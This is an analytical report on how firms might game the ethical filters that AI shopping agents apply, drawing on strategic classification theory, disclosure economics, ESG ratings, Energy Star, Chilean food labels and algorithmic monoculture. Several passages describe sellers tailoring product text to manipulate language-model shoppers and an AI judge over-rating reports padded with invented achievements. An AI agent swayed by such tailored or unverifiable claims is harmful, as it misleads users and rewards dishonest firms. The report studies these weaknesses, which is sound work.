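In the coffee example, any firm less than 20 points short will game the filter, so the provider could raise the pass mark by 19 points. A firm exactly at the old standard would buy 19 points of signals for 95 and still gain 5. A firm one point below it would need 20 points, which cost as much as passing is worth, so it wouldn't try. The filter would be accurate again, but the honest firm at the old standard would have spent 95 on signals that do nothing for growers. The firm that was 4 points short would also lose its reason to improve, because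 even if it spent 80 on conduct to reach the old standard, it would still have to buy the other 19 points.

The provider would also have to know what gaming costs each firm. If a company with a large marketing department can gain each point at a cost of 2 instead of 5, it can afford 49 points. It would then pass even if it started 30 points below the old standard.

Finding the best rule can be hard even with this knowledge. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for costs with a simple structure, such as the price of the extra books. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), the same is true of finding a local optimum, which is roughly a rule that no small change would improve. These results concern the worst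 case. In an experiment with spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and an inaccurate estimate of its cost.

Keeping the rule secret wouldn't help for long. Hardt and colleagues point out that information leaks out and that outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Working out the rule is especially easy with a shopping agent, because anyone can ask it for coffee as often as they like.

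### When a score leads firms to improve

In the Jury's game, every change counts as manipulation, but a roaster that raises its growers' pay in order to pass has done what the user wanted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allow for such improvements and work out when a scoring rule can lead people to improve instead of gaming it.

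In their classroom example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework scores. The student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to both scores, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test score, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score. To match one hour of studying on both scores, the student needs 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, 80 minutes in total. If the test makes up a share *w* of the grade, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade, cheating adds 3*w* and copying adds 3(1 − *w*). Studying therefore raises the grade most when *w* is between one third and two thirds.

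In general, if some mix of unwanted actions can raise every score as much as the wanted action does, with less effort, then no rule that rewards higher scores will make people choose the wanted action. If no such mix exists, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that rewarding a weighted sum of the scores is enough to make people choose it.

This suggests how the firm in the coffee example might prefer conduct, even though a point costs four times as much that way. If the agent checks only one signal, faking it is cheaper. But better pay might show up in several places, such as an audit, a union's reports, growers' own accounts, and the number of growers who stay with the roaster. Suppose spending 20 on conduct raises each of these signals by a point, while faking costs 5 per signal. Faking three signals costs 15, which is still less than conduct, but faking four costs the same as conduct and faking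 five costs 25.

The calculation works only if the firm has to fake each signal separately. If a roaster can paste the same AI-written text into its website, its annual report and a questionnaire, faking all three signals takes little more effort than faking one. An agent that counts favorable sources could easily mistake the three for independent evidence. The model also works only if whoever sets the rule knows how much each action raises each score, and no agent provider knows this about coffee growers' pay.

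People in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model always try to raise their score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead studies people who may not fully understand the rule and who want only a reasonably high chance of passing, as a roaster facing a pass-or-fail filter would.

### Conduct that the filter doesn't measure

Even a filter that firms can't fool may do harm if it measures only part of what matters. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

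Whether the opponents are right depends on how the tasks compete for a teacher's attention. Leaving risk aside, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward per unit of effort on the measured task is

*B*₁ − *sB*₂

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *s* is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If the values are 10 and 12 and each unit displaces half a unit, the best reward is 4. If each unit displaces a whole one, the formula gives −2, and any reward does harm. If the two tasks help each other, *s* is negative and the reward should be more than 10.

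Suppose a shopping agent can verify what a coffee roaster pays growers per pound but not whether it pays them on time. The roaster might raise the price it pays and recover the money by paying three months late. The price did go up, so this isn't gaming in the usual sense, but the growers may be no better off.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show when it is best to offer no bonus. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not how carefully the builder works. If the job is worthless without careful work, the homeowner should pay a fixed fee, because any bonus for speed would lead the builder to focus entirely on speed. By this logic, an agent should sometimes ignore even a perfectly reliable figure for growers' pay.

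But the result depends on builders doing some careful work without extra pay. The warning therefore applies mainly to roasters that already treat their growers well in ways an agent can't see. A roaster that does only the minimum has little unmeasured good conduct to lose, and a filter on pay could still help its growers a lot.

### The case for agents that read everything

*Agentic Shopping Makes Conscious Consumerism Actually Work*, a Substack essay, is much more hopeful. It attributes the failures of ethical shopping to people's limited attention. Hardly anyone reads the details a firm publishes about its supply chain, so the firm exposes its flaws and gets little in return, while competitors that publish nothing look completely normal.

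Firms that behave well would publish more about their conduct, because agents would read all of it and send them customers. Once many firms did so, agents would treat silence as a bad sign, and the remaining firms would have to publish too. In the essay's hypothetical example, an agent choosing a chicken breast could see where the bird lived, whether it got sick and how it was slaughtered, with video footage as evidence. A reader commented that most shoppers would rather not know, and that agents would become one more layer between them and the supply chain.

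The essay contains no data, but part of its argument closely resembles an economic result called unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet or be vague, but can't lie. If the seller says nothing, a rational buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". A seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because one with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller, even a monopolist, can't gain from vagueness and so reveals the number.

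In the same year, Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) described a similar game in which a salesman can conceal facts but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any fact the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Suppose five roasters pay their growers $1.80, $2.00, $2.40, $3.00 and $3.40 a pound. If none of them publishes its price, an agent can only estimate that each pays the average, $2.52. The two that pay more than the average benefit from publishing. The average of the other three is $2.07, so the $2.40 roaster publishes as well. The remaining average is $1.90, so the $2.00 roaster also publishes. Even if the $1.80 roaster publishes nothing, the agent can then infer what it pays.

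In Grossman's model, buyers can believe sellers without an expensive signal like a diploma, because anyone can check what the sellers say. But a coffee roaster that treats growers badly can easily write a paragraph about caring for them, and that paragraph is hard to check.

### What unravelling requires

Grossman's result covers only statements that an outsider can verify afterward at almost no cost, such as the weight of a diamond. It doesn't cover a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can say exactly what "best" means. "We treat our growers fairly" is like the doctor's claim, while "We paid an average of $3.40 a pound last year" is more like the diamond's weight, if someone independent can see the invoices.

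If nobody can check the prices that roasters publish, treating silence as a bad sign makes the filter worse. A roaster that pays $1.80 can publish a price of $3.40, and the agent will accept it while rejecting any honest roaster that hasn't published a price.

Grossman's second solution for qualities that are hard to verify is a warranty. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car is built, but they can see whether it breaks down, so the maker of a good car can promise to cover breakdowns. Most ethical claims can't be backed this way because the conduct they describe doesn't affect how the product performs. A grower's poverty, for example, doesn't make coffee spoil sooner.

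The buyer must also know that the seller has the information. A roaster that buys from importers may not know what the growers were paid, so its silence may not mean it is hiding anything. But if agents excuse such roasters, other roasters have a reason not to ask what their growers were paid.

Milgrom adds that the buyer must be able to tell when the seller is withholding something. Otherwise the seller reports only the favourable facts. This is a problem for the Substack essay's claim that firms could report whatever they think customers care about, with no common standard. An agent could get around this by asking every roaster the same question, which few shoppers would do before buying a bag of coffee. If it asked what each roaster paid per pound on average for all its beans, for example, a refusal to answer would be easy to see.

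Buyers also have to agree on what counts as bad news, and Grossman assumes they are all identical. Users who care about growers would mostly agree that lower pay is worse, but the essay also mentions shoppers who care about a company's politics. A firm that doesn't disclose its politics could be on either side, so an agent can't draw the same conclusion from its silence for every user.

Finally, the agent has to be as skeptical as the buyers in the theory, and current models may not be. In Chuang and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge rated climate reports higher after a rewrite added achievements, some of them invented. An agent could be told to assume the worst about anything a firm leaves out, but it is unclear whether it would do so consistently.

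### Cheaper faking and cheaper checking

AI makes it easier for a firm to fake evidence that is just text it writes itself, but it also makes claims easier to check where an independent record exists. An agent can look up a certificate with its issuer, read what it covers, compare a firm's website with its official filings, and search for lawsuits in Spanish. A roaster whose certificate covers only 6% of its beans would find it harder to mislead an agent that did all this than to mislead almost any human customer.

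Agents don't make it easier to check a business's conduct when records are missing or wrong. An agent could have read every pollution audit in Gujarat without learning of most violations, because the audits omitted them.

Cameras and sensors could create some of the missing records. According to the essay, farms will install them anyway, to work more efficiently and keep animals healthy. Continuous footage from a barn would meet Milgrom's condition better than a selection of clips, because an agent could notice if any footage was missing. But an outsider would still have to confirm that the camera was in the right barn, and cameras don't show what a grower earns.

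Nobody appears to have measured how much shopping agents change either cost. Suppose AI cuts the cost of gaining a point through text from 5 to 1, while better checking raises the cost of gaining one through a forged record from 5 to 25. The firm from the earlier example still needs 4 points, and each still costs 20 to gain through conduct. If the filter accepts text, the firm spends 4 on writing and keeps 96. If the filter accepts only records the agent can check, forgery would cost the full 100, so the firm does better to spend 80 on improving its conduct and keep 20.

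## What did firms do when earlier ethical filters and labels began to matter?

Long before AI agents, investors and shoppers used simple tests to find companies and products that did less harm. Economists have studied several cases in which such a test began to influence investment or sales. These cases help test the theory that a firm improves its conduct only where that is the cheapest way to pass, though they can't show how firms will respond to a shopping agent.

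Makers of refrigerators and packaged food changed their products to earn a good label or avoid a bad one, but investment funds that screened companies for ethics seem mostly to have favoured companies that published more information.

### Funds that promise to invest ethically

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the three areas in which investors judge a company's behaviour. An ESG fund promises customers that it will consider that behaviour when it buys shares, so it is an ethical filter run by professionals. *Do ESG funds make stakeholder-friendly investments?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2022) tested whether the filter worked.

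The researchers compared 147 US funds that described themselves as ESG funds between 2010 and 2018 with 2,428 other funds that the same managers ran in those years. Using the same managers rules out the explanation that some managers are more careful than others. The researchers measured companies' conduct with Violation Tracker, a database in which the nonprofit Good Jobs First records penalties under federal law. Unsafe workplaces are the most common violation, and others include unpaid wages and pollution.

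Each fund's figure is the share of its money in companies with a violation that year. A fund with $10 in such companies and $30 in others gets 25%. The table shows the average across all the funds and how far the ESG funds differed from the others.

| Share of the fund's money in companies that | Average (%) | Difference for ESG funds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| broke any federal law in the database | 50.5 | +2.6 |
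| broke labour law | 36.9 | +3.8 |
| broke environmental law | 15.1 | +1.3 (could be chance) |
| broke consumer protection law | 13.1 | −2.3 |
| disclosed their direct carbon emissions | 62.6 | +9.3 |

ESG funds invested more in companies that had broken labour law. They were also much more likely to hold companies that disclosed their emissions, but those emissions were no lower. Indirect emissions per dollar of revenue, such as those from suppliers and customers, were higher by about 14% of the average.

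Raghunandan and Rajgopal suspect that fund managers relied on ESG scores, which rating agencies sell to investors who don't have time to investigate every company. The ESG funds' holdings scored higher than the other funds' holdings on two leading scores, KLD and Asset4. The researchers then compared each company with itself in other years to see what accompanied a higher score. Both scores were higher when a company disclosed more, but penalties for breaking the law made no measurable difference. In years when a company disclosed its direct emissions, its Asset4 score was 3.9 points higher on average, regardless of how much it emitted. That is nearly as large as the 4.5-point gap between the ESG funds and the others.

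A fund might also buy shares in a badly behaved company to push it to improve, but companies' records didn't get better as more ESG funds held their shares. Of the measures the researchers tried, only emissions disclosure was related to ESG fund ownership.

The study doesn't prove that companies published more to attract these funds. Size may explain some of the results, since a company with hundreds of workplaces is more likely to have at least one violation and also tends to publish more. The database includes only violations that an agency detected and penalized. Some funds may care about ethics only where it affects profits, though the researchers found ethical reasons for choosing or avoiding shares, with no mention of financial consequences, in the prospectuses of 22 of the 25 largest funds.

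ESG funds had research budgets that an ordinary shopper lacks, and they charged for their judgement, but they could still miss serious problems. According to Raghunandan and Rajgopal, most ESG funds based in Britain held shares in the British clothing retailer Boohoo until July 2020, when reports emerged of modern slavery in factories that made its clothes.

### Why the scores disagree

ESG scores also differ a lot between agencies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. If two agencies ranked companies identically, the correlation between their ratings would be close to 1, as it is for credit ratings (0.99). For ESG ratings, it averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. On social questions alone, such as the treatment of workers, the average was 0.42.

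Agencies can disagree because they cover different subjects. One might count a company's lobbying while another ignores it. They can also measure the same subject differently. One might judge the treatment of workers by how many quit, and another by how many sue. They can also give the same subject different weights in the overall rating. To separate these causes, the researchers sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how each agency combined them. Differences in measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in coverage for 38%, and differences in weight for only 6%.

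A shopping agent can easily ask users how much they care about workers compared with animals. But unless users' priorities differ far more than the agencies' do, their answers would settle only a small part of the disagreement. Two agents that judged companies only on their treatment of workers could still rank them very differently.

Some of the measurement problem comes from the agencies' general impressions of companies. A company that did well in one category tended to do well in the others with the same agency. After allowing for differences between companies and between categories, this effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. The study didn't test language models, but a model exposed to many favorable stories about a coffee roaster might likewise rate it generously on growers' pay when the evidence is unclear.

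Investors pay for ESG ratings, not the companies being rated, so these results can't be blamed on the conflict of interest that spoiled the pollution audits in Gujarat. But an independent evaluator can still misjudge companies if it has to rely on what they choose to report, and in 2014 companies had wide discretion over what to report.

Berg and colleagues argue that disagreement among rating agencies weakens a company's reason to improve. If a company spends money on better working conditions and fewer workers quit, an agency that looks at resignations will raise the company's score, while one that counts lawsuits may not. Yet both of the scores that Raghunandan and Rajgopal examined rose with the amount a company disclosed. If that holds for other agencies, publishing more is a safer investment than behaving better, because it raises the company's score at whichever agency a customer uses.

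### Refrigerators that just qualify

Energy Star is a US government label for energy-efficient products. To earn it, a refrigerator must use a set percentage less electricity than the federal maximum for its type. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised that percentage from 10% to 15% in 2004 and to 20% in 2008. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2022) examined how manufacturers responded, using data on the full-size refrigerators on sale between 2003 and 2011.

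Most models either just met the legal minimum or just qualified for Energy Star. If manufacturers had ignored the label, there would be no reason for models to cluster at its requirement. When the EPA changed the requirement, the cluster moved too. The EPA usually announces a new requirement a year in advance, and within that year manufacturers brought out models that met it. They also discontinued the models that no longer qualified. Over time, fewer models were at the legal minimum and more were at the Energy Star requirement.

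The refrigerators did become more efficient, so this isn't gaming. Models that met the 20% requirement used an average of 504 kilowatt-hours a year, compared with 615 for models that had never qualified, even though the certified ones were slightly larger. The label didn't cause all of this 18% difference, since technology was improving anyway. But the cluster of models moved with the requirement from 10% to 15% to 20%, which is hard to explain without the label.

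Manufacturers mostly improved their models only enough to earn the label, and few models went further unless the EPA had announced a stricter requirement. Houde argues that a yes-or-no label can discourage manufacturers from making highly efficient models if enough shoppers look only at the label. Manufacturers may also hold back improvements so that the EPA doesn't set the next requirement higher.

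The same could happen with growers' pay. The five roasters pay $1.80, $2.00, $2.40, $3.00 and $3.40 a pound. If an agent accepted any roaster that verifiably paid at least $3.00, the $2.40 roaster might start paying $3.00, while the two that pay least might decide that passing would cost too much. The $3.40 roaster could pay growers 40 cents less without losing a sale. If all this happened, three roasters would pass instead of two, but the average would rise only from $2.52 to $2.56.

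The Energy Star requirement also depends on the refrigerator's features. Larger models and models with ice makers can use more electricity and still qualify. Among models that met the 20% requirement, 71% had an ice maker, compared with 40% of those that never qualified. Wealthier buyers may like both ice makers and Energy Star, so this doesn't show that manufacturers added ice makers to qualify. But a user who wants to use as little electricity as possible could do better with a small uncertified refrigerator than with a large certified one.

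Houde estimated the label's value from the change in 2008, when 1,193 of the 2,752 models in one large retailer's data lost their certification but were otherwise unchanged. Compared with other refrigerators, their suggested prices fell by 1.7% to 5.9%, and the prices customers paid fell by 0.9% to 2.9%. Two other comparisons gave similar results, with an overall range of 1% to 6%. So a fairly small reward was enough to shape what manufacturers offered. It helped that they knew exactly what the label required and that applying cost almost nothing.

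### Warning labels on food in Chile

Chile took the opposite approach and made companies label their less healthy products. A food must carry a warning if its concentration of sugar or calories exceeds a fixed limit. Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, found that shoppers switched from labelled to unlabelled products, mostly when they had wrongly believed that the labelled ones were healthy. Companies changed many of their recipes, and products clustered at the limits.

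The researchers also modeled the market, with shoppers choosing foods and companies choosing prices and recipes. They estimated that the labels made consumers better off by an amount equal to 1.8% of their spending, and that the companies' responses added to the benefit. Shoppers would have gained from the warnings even if companies had only changed how they described their food. But the new recipes also helped people who ignored the labels, who would otherwise have gone on eating just as much sugar.

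A later study, *Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025), estimates that consumers cut their sugar intake by 9% and calories by 6%. They mostly switched to another product of the same kind, such as a different cereal, and did so more when the label told them something new. How much products clustered at the limits also varied a lot between types of food, as the theory would predict if some recipes are harder to change than others.

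The result about new information may matter most for ethical filters. A warning about a company that everyone already distrusts probably changes few purchases, but an agent that revealed low pay at a brand with a caring image could change many more. Such a brand would also have the most to lose from an accurate filter.

The Chilean limits apply to sugar and calories, but most shoppers presumably care about their health. A company can avoid the warning by replacing sugar with a sweetener, regardless of how the sweetener affects health.

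### Measuring the harm or reading about it

A laboratory can measure the sugar in a box of cereal or the electricity a refrigerator uses, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the test. A company that wants to pass therefore has to change the product, unless it can cheat the test. ESG scores had to cover conduct that nobody can measure in a laboratory, and the two scores that Raghunandan and Rajgopal studied responded to how much companies wrote about that conduct.

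These cases suggest that firms improve their conduct when a filter measures harm directly and outsiders can repeat the measurement, and improve their reports when the filter relies on what they report. Both patterns have exceptions.

Volkswagen cheated on a physical measurement by installing software in its diesel cars that recognized an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test was running. Similarly, a worker at Ali Enterprises said that fire extinguishers appeared there only on audit days. A measurement is good evidence only if it reflects what happens when nobody is checking. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025) describes the Volkswagen scandal as a prominent case of manipulated data, but says that companies more commonly leave their data alone and describe themselves in a misleading way. It cites a 2022 check of 247 businesses by Australia's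 consumer regulator, which found misleading environmental claims at 57% of them.

Energy Star is an exception in the other direction, because for most of its history the EPA relied on manufacturers to report which of their models qualified. In 2010, after government investigators found the program too lenient, the EPA began to require independent testing for some products. A few refrigerator models also lost the label that year because a faulty test procedure had led manufacturers to underestimate the models' electricity use. Yet manufacturers had been redesigning their refrigerators long before 2010. One likely reason is that they already had to test every model to comply with federal limits and a mandatory energy label, so a false figure could have got them into trouble with the government. A company's own report may be fairly reliable if the company must give the same figure to someone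 who can punish it for lying.

Some ESG funds also did better than the rest. In 2018, the research company Morningstar began to award funds a Low Carbon mark based on estimates of the carbon risk of the companies they held. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that the companies held by these funds had lower direct emissions per dollar of revenue than those held by ordinary funds, by about a fifth of the average. Funds that only described themselves as focused on green industries showed no such advantage. Morningstar awarded most of the marks after the years studied, partly on the basis of emissions in those years, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. But it suggests that a filter based on even a rough estimate of harm can work better than one that rewards disclosure.

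ESG funds also held fewer companies that had broken consumer protection law. The Department of Justice often brings these cases, and they get a lot of press, so fund managers may have noticed them without looking for them. Similarly, the AI travel agents tended to avoid the more notorious animal attractions.

Four or five cases can't establish a general rule, and they differ in other ways too. Chile's warnings are compulsory, so a food company couldn't avoid one by staying silent. A government agency runs Energy Star, and federal law backs the figures. The ESG ratings were private, and much of the reporting behind them was voluntary. The threat of punishment may have done more to keep food companies and refrigerator makers honest than the ease of measuring sugar and electricity. Cereals and refrigerators are also single products, while an ESG score has to cover a whole company, including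 subsidiaries and suppliers it may know little about.

### What differs when an AI agent does the reading

An agent could avoid some of the mistakes that people made in these cases. Refrigerators in the United States carry a second label, EnergyGuide, which estimates what each model costs to run. Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, found that the simple Energy Star label helped some shoppers pay attention to energy, but led others to put less effort into using the more accurate but more complicated figures. An agent can read those figures instantly. If it ranked refrigerators by electricity use instead of checking for the Energy Star label, a manufacturer would have a reason to make its models more efficient than Energy Star requires.

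Agents won't necessarily look past a label to the exact figures. If an agent treated the Energy Star label the way agents in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop treated the "Overall Pick" tag, it would behave like a shopper who looks only at the star. Exact figures also help only if someone has measured them.

An agent could also check the legal record of every company on its shortlist, which a person choosing a jacket is unlikely to do. The ESG scores don't appear to reflect these records. The median penalty for breaking labour law in Raghunandan and Rajgopal's data was less than $20,000, too little to affect a large company's profits or attract much attention. The agent would have to adjust for company size, or it would tend to reject large employers just for having more workplaces. It would also learn little about a coffee grower in Colombia, because the data covers violations of US federal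 law.

If the agent relies on companies' own texts instead, it may repeat the rating agencies' mistake of rewarding whoever publishes the most. It is hard to say how well AI can detect misleading claims in such texts. Calamai and colleagues reviewed 61 works on automatic greenwashing detection and found that no dataset of verified cases exists. Researchers have mostly tested whether software can recognize features such as vague wording or a climate topic, rather than whether it can recognize that a company is misleading its customers.

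Refrigerator makers also knew the requirement a year in advance and could count on it to last for several years, whereas an agent's criteria are usually unpublished and may change with every new version of the model. This instability makes gaming harder, but it can also discourage a firm from improving its conduct.

Suppose a coffee roaster could pass the filter either by buying a $60,000 water treatment system that stops it polluting a river, or by spending $5,000 on text. Passing brings in $5,000 a month either way, so the text pays for itself in one month and the treatment system in a year. If the agent stops considering water pollution after two months, the roaster is $5,000 ahead if it chose the text and $50,000 behind if it chose the treatment system.

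If every new version still rewarded clean water, the roaster's choice would depend on how far ahead it planned. Buying new text every two months would cost $30,000 a year, so the treatment system would become cheaper after two years, ignoring running costs. Changing the criteria often can therefore favour good conduct, but only if the changes affect how the agent looks for evidence and not which conduct it rewards.

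## What changes when many agents share one ethical filter?

The examples so far have mostly involved one firm and one filter. But if a few AI agents do much of people's shopping, a single filter could determine a large part of a firm's sales. Monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same or closely similar models, data or criteria. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop.

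Shopping agents can share a filter in three ways. Several companies may build their agents on the same language model, so the agents share its biases. Agents built on different models may get their facts from the same source, such as a ratings agency or a product catalogue. Or agent providers may adopt the same published criteria, such as accepting only coffee with a particular certificate. Depending on what the agents share, a dishonest coffee roaster would look for wording that the model favours, try to improve its rating or catalogue entry, or get the certificate as cheaply as it can.

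A writer for Search Engine Journal found a possible case of bad shared data in October 2026. The test gave three Claude models the same 20 water bottles from Shopify's catalogue and asked each model 50 times to buy one. The catalogue listed 447,221 reviews for one bottle, but the maker's page showed 6,537. Haiku 4.5 chose that bottle 45 times and Sonnet 5 39 times, usually citing the review count, which neither could check. Opus 5 always chose a different bottle.

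### One target or ten

Suppose tailoring text to a filter costs a roaster 15, and the whole market is worth 100 to it. If every agent uses the same filter, the roaster spends 15 and gains 100. If ten unrelated filters each cover a tenth of the market, tailoring text to any one of them costs 15 and brings in only 10, so the roaster does better not to tailor its text to any of them.

Now suppose that paying growers fairly costs the roaster 60, leaving it with 40, and satisfies every filter without tailoring. Gaming one shared filter would leave it with 85, but gaming ten separate filters would lose it money. With ten filters, paying fairly becomes the most profitable choice, even though it costs the same as before.

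This works only if the filters are unrelated. If text written for one filter worked just 6% as well on the other nine, it would bring in 15.4, and gaming would be profitable again. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a mousepad description rewritten by GPT-4.1 raised the mousepad's market share by 21.8 percentage points when GPT-4.1 did the shopping, by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4, and by 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the last gain could be chance. The smaller gains are 24% and 9% of the largest, which gives some idea of how far tailoring carries over. A single product is weak evidence, but even 9% would make gaming profitable in the example. Real markets also don't divide evenly among filters, and a filter that controlled 40% of sales would be worth gaming on its own.

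Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against most of the usual objections and doubt that a variety of algorithms reliably discourages gaming. They write mainly about hiring, where an applicant might do best to pick one employer and game its algorithm. But an applicant needs only one job, while a roaster that gets past one filter in ten wins only a tenth of the market. Variety should therefore deter sellers more than job applicants.

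They also describe a case in which every college accepts either of two admission tests, so each student prepares for whichever one suits them. A shared filter that accepted any of five fair-pay certificates would have a similar effect, because a roaster could get the most lenient one and pass with every agent.

Firms that aim at the same target can also cancel out each other's efforts. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested this with skincare brands and three language models. When all the brands adopted the same optimization strategy, each one's payoff fell from 0.802 to 0.007 on the study's own scale. Brands that didn't take part got no recommendations, so an honest firm might have to pay for tailoring just to stay visible.

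### How a more accurate filter can give worse results

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that everyone can end up worse off when they all use the most accurate filter available. In the paper's model, two employers each hire one applicant, in random order. Each employer can rank the applicants using its own judgement or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both employers the same ranking. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each employer does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

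Suppose three small roasters each have one bag of coffee left, and only one of them pays its growers fairly. Two shoppers' agents buy one bag each, in random order. An agent that relies on its own judgement ranks the fair roaster first 50% of the time, second 20% and last 30%. The shared filter does better, ranking it first 58% of the time, second 20% and last 22%.

If both agents use the shared filter, one of them gets the fair coffee whenever the filter ranks it first or second, which is 78% of the time. If they judge independently, the first agent to buy gets the fair coffee 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second agent picks the fair coffee from the two remaining bags 60% of the time. It ranks the fair coffee first 50% of the time and second 20% of the time, and in half of those second-place cases the first agent has already taken the bag it prefers. One of the two agents therefore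 gets the fair coffee 80% of the time.

Yet each shopper has a reason to switch to the shared filter. Switching raises a shopper's chance of getting the fair coffee from 40% to 46% if the other shopper doesn't use the shared filter, and from 37.6% to 39% if the other does. Once both have switched, each has a 39% chance, down from 40% when neither used it, because two copies of the same judgement repeat the mistakes that a second independent judgement can correct.

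The result matters less for shopping than for hiring, because a roaster can usually sell to everyone who wants its coffee. If the roaster had enough stock, each shopper would get the fair coffee 58% of the time with the shared filter and 50% without it. The paradox applies mainly to goods in short supply, such as a small farm's harvest, and even then the loss may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture in that market doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

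### When the same honest firms fail everywhere

A shared filter also changes which businesses lose sales because of its mistakes. Suppose that 100 honest roasters sell only through agents and that every filter wrongly rejects 10% of them. The roasters lose 10% of their sales on average, whether the agents share one filter or use ten unrelated filters that each cover a tenth of the market. The table shows how many roasters lose each share of their sales.

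| Share of sales lost | One shared filter | Ten unrelated filters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 35 |
| 10% | 0 | 39 |
| 20% | 0 | 19 |
| 30% | 0 | 6 |
| 40% to 90% | 0 | 1 |
| All | 10 | 0 |

If a roaster goes out of business when it loses more than 30% of its sales, the shared filter drives ten honest roasters out of business, compared with about one for the separate filters. The closed roasters' customers will still buy coffee, possibly from a dishonest roaster that the filter let through.

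Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this pattern outcome homogenization in *Picking on the Same Person*, and worry that it shuts some people out of whole areas of life. Hedden and Raghavan mention Kyle Behm, whose job applications repeatedly failed. He eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

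Even so, Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture needn't leave more people without work. If 90 employers hire one person each from 100 applicants, ten applicants will miss out however the employers choose. Once the top applicant takes a job, the next employer moves on to the runner-up. Shopping largely lacks this protection, because the top roaster doesn't leave the market after one sale. Hedden and Raghavan accept that fewer people would succeed under monoculture if every employer hired anyone above a fixed score. They consider this unrealistic for jobs, but it is a fair description of how an ethical filter with a pass mark treats sellers.

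They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm tends to favour businesses with a track record. A new roaster without one might fail a shared filter and never get the customers who would help it build one. With ten filters, one might let it through, and the others could use the result.

Using several language models may not spread the losses much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate real résumés, then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview when each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen model, compared with 0.3% if the employers chose applicants at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the 20% figure overstates the number of mistakes.

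### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Kim and colleagues also compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. As models improve, their remaining mistakes may therefore become more alike.

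This limits what a user could gain by asking several agents whether a roaster pays fairly. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but counting votes couldn't show which one.

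Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warn that estimates of similarity between models depend on how often independent models would be expected to agree. Suppose two independent models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If every question is equally hard, they should both be right or both wrong 68% of the time. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each gets 60% of the others right, they will match 76% of the time even if they have nothing else in common. When the researchers accounted for question difficulty, much of the apparent similarity between models disappeared, and some pairs looked slightly less alike than chance would predict.

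The correction can also hide real similarity. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, because any question that nearly all of them got wrong counted as hard. Their similarity became visible as the researchers added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right for the models in this dataset.

A certificate that covers only 6% of a roaster's beans is hard for any model to judge. If it misleads all of them, the roaster passes everywhere, however much the models differ in other ways. Why the models make the same mistake hardly matters to a firm gaming the filters, but it does affect the remedy, since a more varied set of models won't help much if the evidence misleads them all.

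### Do agents recommend the same products?

Reusens and colleagues cite early evidence that AI agents' choices vary less than people's, and note that few researchers have studied what this means for markets. Later evidence is mixed. Models from different companies often leave out the same brands, but different models often choose different products from the same list.

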